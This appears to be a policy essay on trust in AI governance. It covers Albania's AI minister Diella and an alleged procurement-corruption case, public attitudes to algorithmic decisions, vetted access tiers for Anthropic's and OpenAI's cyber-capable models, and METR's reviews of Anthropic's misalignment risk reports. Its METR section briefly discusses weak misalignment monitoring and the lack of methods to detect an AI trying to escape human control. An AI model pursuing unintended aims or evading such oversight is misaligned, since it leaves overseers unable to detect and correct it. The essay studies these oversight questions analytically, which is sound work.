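In December 2025, three months after Diella's appointment, Albania's special anti-corruption court ordered house arrest for senior AKSHI officials. Prosecutors allege the officials helped a criminal group control the agency's contracts. According to Tirana Times' *Arrest Exposes Albania’s Crime-Politics Nexus* (2026), the case covers 19 procurement procedures worth up to about €59 million in total, some of them classified as state secrets. The accused include the agency's former director, Mirlinda Karçanaj, and its deputy director. French police arrested one of the two alleged ringleaders in July 2026, and Albanian police arrested the other in August.

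The allegations remain unproven. None of the accused had been indicted by mid-August, and Diella's development was not among the suspect tenders, according to IntelliNews' *Agency behind Albania's AI minister faces corruption investigation* (2026). An appeals court overturned part of the seizure of assets worth more than €40 million. The investigation was still under way in October, when Karçanaj spent more than three hours at the special prosecutor's office (Gazeta Shqip's *Ish-drejtuesja e AKSHI-t, Mirlinda Karçanaj del pas 3 orësh nga SPAK!*).

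Some see the investigation as a reason for confidence. In a *New York Times* article reposted by Alfapress, the legal scholar Andi Hoxhaj said he understood the scepticism but pointed out that the government had not interfered with the prosecutors. Diella has had no visible part in the case, and Hoxhaj's point suggests that Albania's best safeguard against corrupt tenders so far has been an independent prosecutor with the power to arrest people.

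The alleged methods also show that an unbiased bid-scoring program could do little by itself to prevent fraud. Prosecutors say that officials chose the winners in advance and inflated the contracts' value. For example, an official might write a specification that requires a certificate held by only one company. A program that correctly scored five bids against this specification would reject four and choose the favoured company, and its records would show nothing wrong. To catch the fraud, the program would have to check whether the specification was justified, which means reviewing the decisions of the officials who run it.

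Rama defends Albania's record by saying that contracts awarded without competition fell from 31% of procedures in 2012 to 2.4% last year, and that only 23% of contracts attracted a single bid in 2025, compared with 32.3% in the European Union. If the figures are right, they are signs of more open procedures. But a tender with a predetermined winner can still attract several bids, so neither figure measures the rigging that prosecutors allege.

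### Do people prefer an algorithm to a corrupt official?

In making this offer, Rama assumed that people who distrust officials will welcome a machine. Many people show algorithm aversion, a preference for human judgement even where an algorithm does better. Castelo (2024), in *Perceived corruption reduces algorithm aversion*, found that this aversion is weaker among people who perceive corruption. This supports Rama's political instinct, but people with a weaker aversion may still prefer human judgement. For example, if the share of people who would choose an algorithm over an official rose from 30% to 45% in a corrupt country, most would still choose the official.

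Related experiments have found that people think AI is more impartial than human decision-makers but still want humans to allocate scarce resources. That preference reversed when researchers drew attention to human bias. In other experiments, liberals and conservatives were more willing to let AI shape a policy when the existing policy reflected the other side's politics. In both sets of experiments, people seem to welcome AI partly because it would take power from someone they distrust.

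*Fairness Perceptions of Algorithmic Decision-Making* (2021), a review, found 14 studies comparing the perceived fairness of human and algorithmic decisions, with inconsistent results. In one, a survey of Dutch adults, 54% expected a fairer decision from AI and 33% from a human. Another found that people thought algorithms were fairer for simple decisions and humans fairer for complex ones, because an algorithm does not take account of particular circumstances. The Dutch families suffered because the officials applying the rule did not take account of circumstances such as a missing receipt or a late payment, even though an allowance based on income and hours looks like a simple decision.

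*Algorithmic Transference* reports 13 preregistered studies with 3,724 participants on government failures in areas such as benefits and law enforcement. People generalized more from one AI system's failure to other AI systems than from one official's failure to other officials. The paper's explanation is that people see AI systems as members of one group, but see human officials more as individuals. If Diella awarded a contract corruptly, Albanians might also lose confidence in a sound AI system at a hospital or tax office.

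The Dutch case doesn't clearly show this effect. The Netherlands is not among the seven OECD countries most sceptical of government AI, even though it had one of the best-known failures. Opinion there may have recovered by 2025, or many people may have blamed the officials and the law rather than the software.

None of these studies tested whether an algorithm reduced corruption. They measured what participants expected of an algorithm, and a common reason for accepting one is that it has no motive of its own. But the people who choose its data, write its instructions and decide when to override it do have motives. A corrupt official could find a trusted program more useful than an untrusted one, because fewer people would question its results.

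The formula for contested decisions, applied here to invented figures, can show how trust in an AI minister might leave more rigged tenders standing. Suppose officials rig 20 of every 100 tenders. Losing bidders who distrust the officials challenge 40% of the rigged tenders and win half of those challenges, so 4 are corrected and 16 stand. If bidders trust an AI minister and challenge only 10%, again winning half, just 5% of the rigged tenders are corrected. If the same officials control the AI and keep rigging 20 tenders, 19 will stand. The AI would have to reduce rigging to about 17 tenders to leave the same 16 standing. In this example, an AI that people accept but cannot check has to reduce rigging considerably before the public gains anything.

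### Who can contest a decision

Dutch parents could formally challenge a decision in several stages, from an objection to the benefits office up to an appeal to the Council of State. But they did not know that a model had scored them, so they could not dispute the score or point out that nationality had contributed to it. Even the official reviewing the file could not have told them why the score was high. Parents could contest only the demand for repayment, and the courts sided with the office on that.

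Civil society organisations succeeded where individuals could not. In February 2020 a group of them won a court case in The Hague that stopped the government from using SyRI, another system that combined personal data to find likely benefit and tax cheats. The court objected that nobody outside could check how the system worked. Campaigners can challenge a whole method, while a parent who wins an appeal usually changes only one decision.

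Rival companies have the most reason to object to Albanian procurement decisions, and they have lawyers and a financial interest in finding mistakes. They are better placed to challenge a decision than the Dutch parents were, as long as they are free to complain. Prosecutors suspect that in 2025 criminals kidnapped a technology entrepreneur and threatened him with death to make him withdraw appeals against more than a dozen AKSHI tenders. If this is true, someone thought those appeals were an effective check. Replacing the officials with software would not protect a bidder from such threats, but police protection or anonymous complaints might.

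It is also unclear whom a losing bidder would challenge over a contract awarded by Diella. MIR Online's *Transparent, Incorruptible—and Unaccountable?* asks whether the prime minister, the supervising official or the company behind the model would be responsible for the award. The decree suggests it would be Rama, while his November speech suggests it would be human decision-makers in the purchasing bodies. The government has said that Diella's decisions will be auditable, but IntelliNews reported that it had not yet fully explained how Diella would oversee tenders.

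To let outsiders audit the system, the government could publish each specification and price ceiling before bidding opens, then release every bid's score, the reasons for it and the version of the program that produced it. A losing bidder or an auditor could rerun the scoring, swap the companies' names and see whether the ranking changed. The same test would have exposed part of the Dutch problem, because anyone with access to the model could have changed an applicant's nationality and seen whether the score changed. The test would not detect a rigged specification, or a model that inferred nationality from other information, so people would still have to read the specifications and compare results between groups. AKSHI should not run these tests while prosecutors are investigating its former leaders.

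These checks would be useful whatever the level of trust. In the Netherlands they would help officials and judges who might otherwise assume that the office is right, and in Albania they would give bidders evidence that doesn't depend on Rama's word. A poll showing that Albanians preferred Diella to their officials would be a poor reason to leave the checks out, since the distrust that makes an AI minister attractive is often a sign that the people running it need watching.

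## Limiting the strongest models to approved users

A developer can reserve its least restricted model for people and organisations it has vetted, and give everyone else a version that refuses dangerous requests. This restriction works without persuading anyone, so it keeps people out whether or not they trust the developer. Distrust can still undermine it if excluded users or countries turn to less protected models, or if voters stop supporting the restriction. The evidence concerns AI directly, but it comes from company rules, outside reviews and news reports. No published study appears to have measured how many attacks the restriction prevents or how many users it drives elsewhere.

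### Two versions of one model

On 9 November 2026, Anthropic released two versions of the same underlying model (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026). Claude Fable 5.2 has strong safeguards in cybersecurity and biology and is open to all users. Organisations doing security or biomedical research can apply for Claude Mythos 5.2, whose safeguards Anthropic relaxes to suit the approved work.

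A single version of a model can't easily serve everybody, because attackers and defenders need the same skills. A model that finds a hole in a hospital's software can help the staff repair it or help a criminal break in, and both may type the same request. Anthropic's generally available models therefore block most cybersecurity work, according to Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026), and this stops many honest users too.

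The policy began in April 2026, after tests showed that an early Mythos model could quickly find thousands of security holes. Anthropic gave the model to about 50 partners, mostly American companies, according to The Manila Times' *Anthropic expands access to powerful Mythos AI model* (2026). Anthropic added 150 more in June. The aim was to give defenders time to fix their software before similar models became generally available or reached criminals, according to Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026). This head start loses its value as other models catch up.

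OpenAI adopted a similar system. Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) described OpenAI's approach in April as a shift from restricting what models can do to verifying who uses them.

### Who qualifies, who decides and who can appeal

Anthropic and OpenAI both sort applicants into tiers. The table draws on Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* and the rules OpenAI publishes for Daybreak, its vetted access programme.

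| Tier | Who can apply | Work it allows |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic, Defense Access | Individuals and organisations | Responding to attacks, analysing malicious software, checking reported flaws |
| Anthropic, Red Team Access | Organisations, up to 75 users | Attacking systems with permission to find their weaknesses |
| Anthropic, Specialized Access | Organisations, up to 25 users | The same for critical systems such as power grids |
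| OpenAI, Daybreak Blue | Individuals and organisations | Defensive work, with fewer refusals on some models |
| OpenAI, Daybreak Red | Organisations | Attacking systems with permission, using specialised models |

Anthropic gives applicants a detailed list of the evidence they need. A small testing firm without an industry accreditation can qualify for Red Team Access with a business registration at least a year old, public information about its services, two testers with recognised certificates, and a recent report or client reference. Meeting these requirements does not guarantee approval. Anthropic decides on applications itself, except those for Specialized Access, which it reviews together with the US government.

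OpenAI weighs the applicant's identity, the risk, the intended use and the applicant's ability to strengthen the wider cybersecurity ecosystem. Applicants can't easily predict how OpenAI will judge the last of these, although its stated principle is to use objective criteria, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI expands its cyber defense program with GPT-5.4-Cyber for vetted researchers*. Buying a contract does not guarantee access.

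Neither Anthropic's nor OpenAI's published rules include an independent appeal. Applicants refused by Anthropic can reapply after seven days, ideally with stronger evidence. Anthropic can also narrow or withdraw access "at any time in our sole discretion" if it sees activity that breaks its policies. In August 2026, OpenAI did not allow retries or appeals. By November, it let people try again if the verification process offered another attempt, but its support staff still could not override a refusal or explain the checks behind it.

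Verification sometimes goes wrong. OpenAI removed some individuals' access after correcting a technical fault in its verification process. It apologised and told them to reapply, but did not promise to restore their access. In *"Trusted Access for Cyber" Failing Verification despite Persona Success*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, a security researcher reports that Anthropic approved him at once, but OpenAI refused him and its support staff could not tell him why. He suspected a bug, because he had first mistakenly applied through the form for organisations.

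### Excluded users, other governments and voters

Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports that many defenders faced high refusal rates from the leading models in 2026. A security firm without access can also lose customers to rivals that have it. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) reports that organisations spent two months lobbying Anthropic for the early Mythos model, and that selective access lets the two companies earn money from dangerous abilities while keeping those abilities from criminals. An excluded firm may reasonably wonder whether it was turned down for security or commercial reasons.

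Some defenders who distrust Anthropic may not apply. Participants normally have to let the company retain their data to watch for misuse, and a security team's data may describe unfixed vulnerabilities in its own systems. Certain organisations have exemptions, and Anthropic plans to let eligible organisations store the data in cloud systems they control.

Other governments have to trust Washington as well as the company. In June 2026 the United States imposed temporary export restrictions on Mythos 5 and Fable 5 that in effect banned foreign users, and Anthropic suspended both models for everyone (Kelly, 2026, *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*). By 27 June the US government had allowed Anthropic to restore Mythos to selected organisations (Moon, 2026, *Anthropic gets US government's permission to redeploy its Mythos cybersecurity AI model*).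 Washington has since lifted the controls, but foreign users now know that a US order can cut them off.

Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models for dangerous abilities, did not get Mythos 5.1 before its release on 1 September. Kelly cites a *Financial Times* report that Anthropic gave similar American organisations access, and that this was the first time the institute had missed a pre-release test of an Anthropic model. The decision raised fears of a "protectionist" trend. Some foreign bodies do get access: The News International's *EU cybersecurity agency granted access to Anthropic's Mythos 5 model for testing* (2026) reports that the European Commission confirmed the agency's access the same month. But a European grid operator that wants Specialized Access still has to satisfy the US government, and across 25 countries fewer people trusted the US government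 to regulate AI than trusted the EU.

Voters have the least information. They cannot test whether Mythos is as dangerous as Anthropic believes, because Anthropic controls access to it. They can elect politicians who would change the law, but they have no say over which firms a company approves. Someone with little confidence in technology companies might suspect that a company calls its product too dangerous for the public to advertise it. The US export restrictions suggest that the danger isn't just marketing, but a sceptical voter may not trust the government's judgement either.

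### METR's reviews of Anthropic

Outside reviewers can check a developer's claims on the public's behalf. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, published such a review on 20 October 2026. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) examined Anthropic's claim that catastrophic risk from misalignment was low as of July. Misalignment here means that a model pursues aims its developer did not intend.

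Their best guess was that Anthropic was right, mainly because its models were not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe, and less because of its safeguards and training. That reassurance weakens with each stronger model. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and doubted that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version also led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

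However, the reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal report and described their review as relatively lightweight. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact it. The company redacted nothing, and the reviewers changed no conclusions while Anthropic reviewed the text before publication. But the public never sees a vetoed review, so published reviews alone can't show that the veto has had no effect.

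METR's terms have improved since it agreed to that review. According to 春夏冬 (2026), in *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限*, Anthropic announced on 15 October that it had begun giving six METR staff nearly the same access to its internal tools as its own risk assessment team, with no Anthropic veto over publication. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, drew on extensive private data. METR agreed that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research. Anthropic could still redact private information, but METR could disclose that Anthropic had done so.

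Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR lacks the independence, staff and authority to restrain the company. Some METR staff have strong social ties to people at AI companies, and METR shares a research centre with some of them. Gyges suggests that such ties would probably disqualify METR under the rules for financial auditors. However, an earlier METR review counts against the suspicion that it goes easy on Anthropic, because it concluded that the company's February report did not adequately support its claim that the risk was very low. Gyges's argument about authority is stronger. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has compared embedded evaluators with the supervisors who work inside banks, but unlike Anthropic, a bank cannot send its supervisors away.

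More authority would not solve every problem. Cotra (2026) points out in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that there are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might try to escape human control. An auditor can confirm that a company ran a test without knowing whether the test measures the danger. Cotra worries that talk of auditing has advanced faster than the science.

METR's reviews of misalignment and automated research do not show whether Anthropic approves the right users. A model could be perfectly obedient and still help a criminal who passed the identity check.

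### Company control, government powers and open weights

The companies that control access know their models best and can act quickly. Anthropic aims to decide on Defense Access applications within two days and can withdraw access when it sees abuse. In *Request Daybreak Access*, OpenAI acknowledges that it does not expect vetting to prevent all misuse and presents it as one layer on top of other safeguards, which is a modest and fair claim. The main weaknesses of company control are that companies have a commercial interest in whom they approve and that a careful company cannot stop a careless rival.

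Amodei wants the government to have more power. In June he complained in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that AI advances far faster than political institutions can respond. His *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November, outlines legislation that would require risk assessments and outside testing, place evaluators inside the companies and let the government block risky training. He opposes a general pause, but the legislation would also make developers wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

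David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that companies bend regulation to their own advantage, according to Axios's *AI leaders beg* (December 2026). The charge has some basis, because testing and risk assessments cost a large company a small share of its income but could keep a small competitor out of the market. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (2026) also criticises a leaked draft bill from Anthropic for how much state law it would have overridden. But the waiting period would fall hardest on the companies with the strongest models, including Anthropic. A legislator who shares Sacks's suspicion could remove much of the advantage and keep the testing by exempting small developers and leaving state laws in force. Leaving things as they are would not avoid the problem, because the same companies already decide who gets access.

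A law would also move the problem of trust to the government, and Americans' confidence in government is at record lows. Critics of state power can point to June, when officials cut off foreign users even though they had none of the powers Amodei proposes.

People who distrust both companies and governments may prefer open-weight models, because nobody can cut off a user who has downloaded one. A small security firm in Nairobi gets the same tool as a large one in California, researchers can study the model's internals, and users can keep confidential data on their own computers. These are serious advantages for a foreign grid operator.

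### Whether distrust makes open release safer

These advantages do not show that open release is safer. The public's opinion of a developer does not affect its model's ability to break into computers. Users can strip the safeguards from a downloaded model, and the developer cannot recall the copies. Anthropic could suspend Fable and Mythos in June because it had not published their weights. A company that restricts a model unnecessarily can still release it later.

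Open release does help defenders, and an invented example shows when that could outweigh the help it gives to attackers. Suppose 100 attackers would each do one unit of harm with the strongest model. If the developer restricts it, five get it anyway and the other 95 use an open model that lets them do half as much, so the harm before any defence is 52.5 units instead of 100. Call this ratio *a* (0.525). Let *c* be the share of computer systems whose defenders have the strongest model under restriction, and *e* the share of harm that the model lets those defenders prevent. The remaining harm is 100*a*(1 − *ce*) under restriction and 100(1 − *e*) under open release, if every defender then uses the model. Open release is safer when

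*e* > (1 − *a*) / (1 − *ac*).

| Harm possible with existing open models, compared with the strongest | Systems covered under restriction | Share of harm defenders must prevent for open release to be safer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 80% | 82% |
| 50% | 40% | 60% |
| 50% | 20% | 53% |
| 90% | 40% | 15% |

In this example, distrust could reduce coverage from 80% to 20% if defenders refuse to apply or a gatekeeper excludes too many of them. Open release would then be easier to justify, but defenders would still have to prevent more than half the harm. The example also favors open release by assuming that every defender would use the model immediately and that excluded defenders have no help.

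A shrinking gap between the strongest model and the open ones would be a better reason to lift a restriction than a poll showing that people distrust the company. Once open models allow 90% as much harm as the strongest model, restricting it protects few people, and even a modest benefit to defenders justifies release. The best open-weight models are Chinese and are some months behind the strongest American ones. A restriction therefore protects people for a matter of months, and developers should review each one as open models improve.

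Developers can also raise coverage without giving customers direct access to the model. Since August, Anthropic has let business customers scan their code with Mythos 5 and receive only a list of flaws and suggested repairs. Partners are building the model into security products in the same way. Customers never give Mythos instructions directly, so they need less vetting. Some risk remains, because a criminal who submitted widely used software for scanning would receive a valuable list of its unrepaired flaws.

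### Evidence that exclusion drives users elsewhere

There is very little evidence that restrictions push people to open-weight models. Most of the visible behaviour suggests that people seek access to the restricted models instead. Organisations lobbied Anthropic, and high demand is delaying its reviews for Red Team Access. The researcher whom OpenAI refused was already using Anthropic's Claude, which is also guarded, and kept using it. He is only one person, and others may have no such alternative.

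These signs are biased towards people who stayed. A firm or criminal who gave up and downloaded an open model would not complain on OpenAI's forum or appear in Anthropic's queue.

Some states have more reason to leave than others. Britain's institute wanted to test Mythos 5.1 itself, so no other model would do. But a government that worries about losing access to its defensive tools might pay for a national model or build on open weights, though these may be weaker. It might do so even if it trusted Anthropic completely, because the June cut-off came from the US government.

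The June suspension could provide better evidence. Anthropic restored Mythos to selected organisations first, so a researcher with usage data could compare their use of open-weight models with that of organisations still waiting. The selected organisations were not a random sample, so the researcher would also need to know how much both groups had used open-weight models before June.

### Replacing trust in one gatekeeper

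Published criteria let applicants predict decisions and outsiders notice unfair ones. Anthropic's evidence list goes furthest toward this. The company also accepts certificates from established industry bodies, so applicants do not depend entirely on its opinion of them. Foreign applicants for Specialized Access would benefit from knowing what the US government looks for.

Appeals would correct some mistaken refusals but would also let in some attackers. Suppose 1,000 honest applicants and 10 attackers apply, and reviewers refuse 50 of the honest applicants and nine of the attackers. If a second reviewer reverses 80% of the mistaken refusals and 10% of the correct ones, 40 more honest applicants get access, along with about one more attacker, roughly doubling the number of attackers admitted. That may be acceptable for Defense Access and reckless for tests of power grids, so the right to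 appeal could depend on the tier.

Several approving bodies could reduce both kinds of error. Suppose three bodies each wrongly approve 10% of attackers and wrongly refuse 5% of honest applicants, and their mistakes are independent.

| Rule | Attackers approved | Honest applicants refused |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One body decides | 10% | 5% |
| Approval by any one of three | 27% | 0.01% |
| Approval by two of three | 2.8% | 0.7% |
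| Approval by all three | 0.1% | 14% |

Requiring approval from two of three gatekeepers does better on both counts than relying on a single one. It also resembles bridging, since a company, a national cybersecurity agency and an industry body have different interests, and an applicant can still get in if one of them dislikes them. The gain shrinks if all three rely on the same identity documents, because a good forgery would then fool them all.

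At present, an attacker whom Anthropic refuses access to its strongest models can apply to OpenAI, so protection depends on the more lenient company. The companies could share the names of applicants caught lying, but a mistaken entry would then shut an honest researcher out of both programmes. A shared list would therefore need an appeals process, which neither company now offers.

Auditors could also check the approvals by rereading a random sample of decisions, submitting fake applications from invented criminals, and comparing refusal rates for small and large firms. METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026) argues that periodic assessments of a whole company are more promising for misalignment than reviews of a single model at release. Periodic checks would suit approvals too, because Anthropic changes its access rules between releases. If Anthropic published approval rates by country,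 foreign governments could see whether their companies fare worse than American companies that submit the same evidence.
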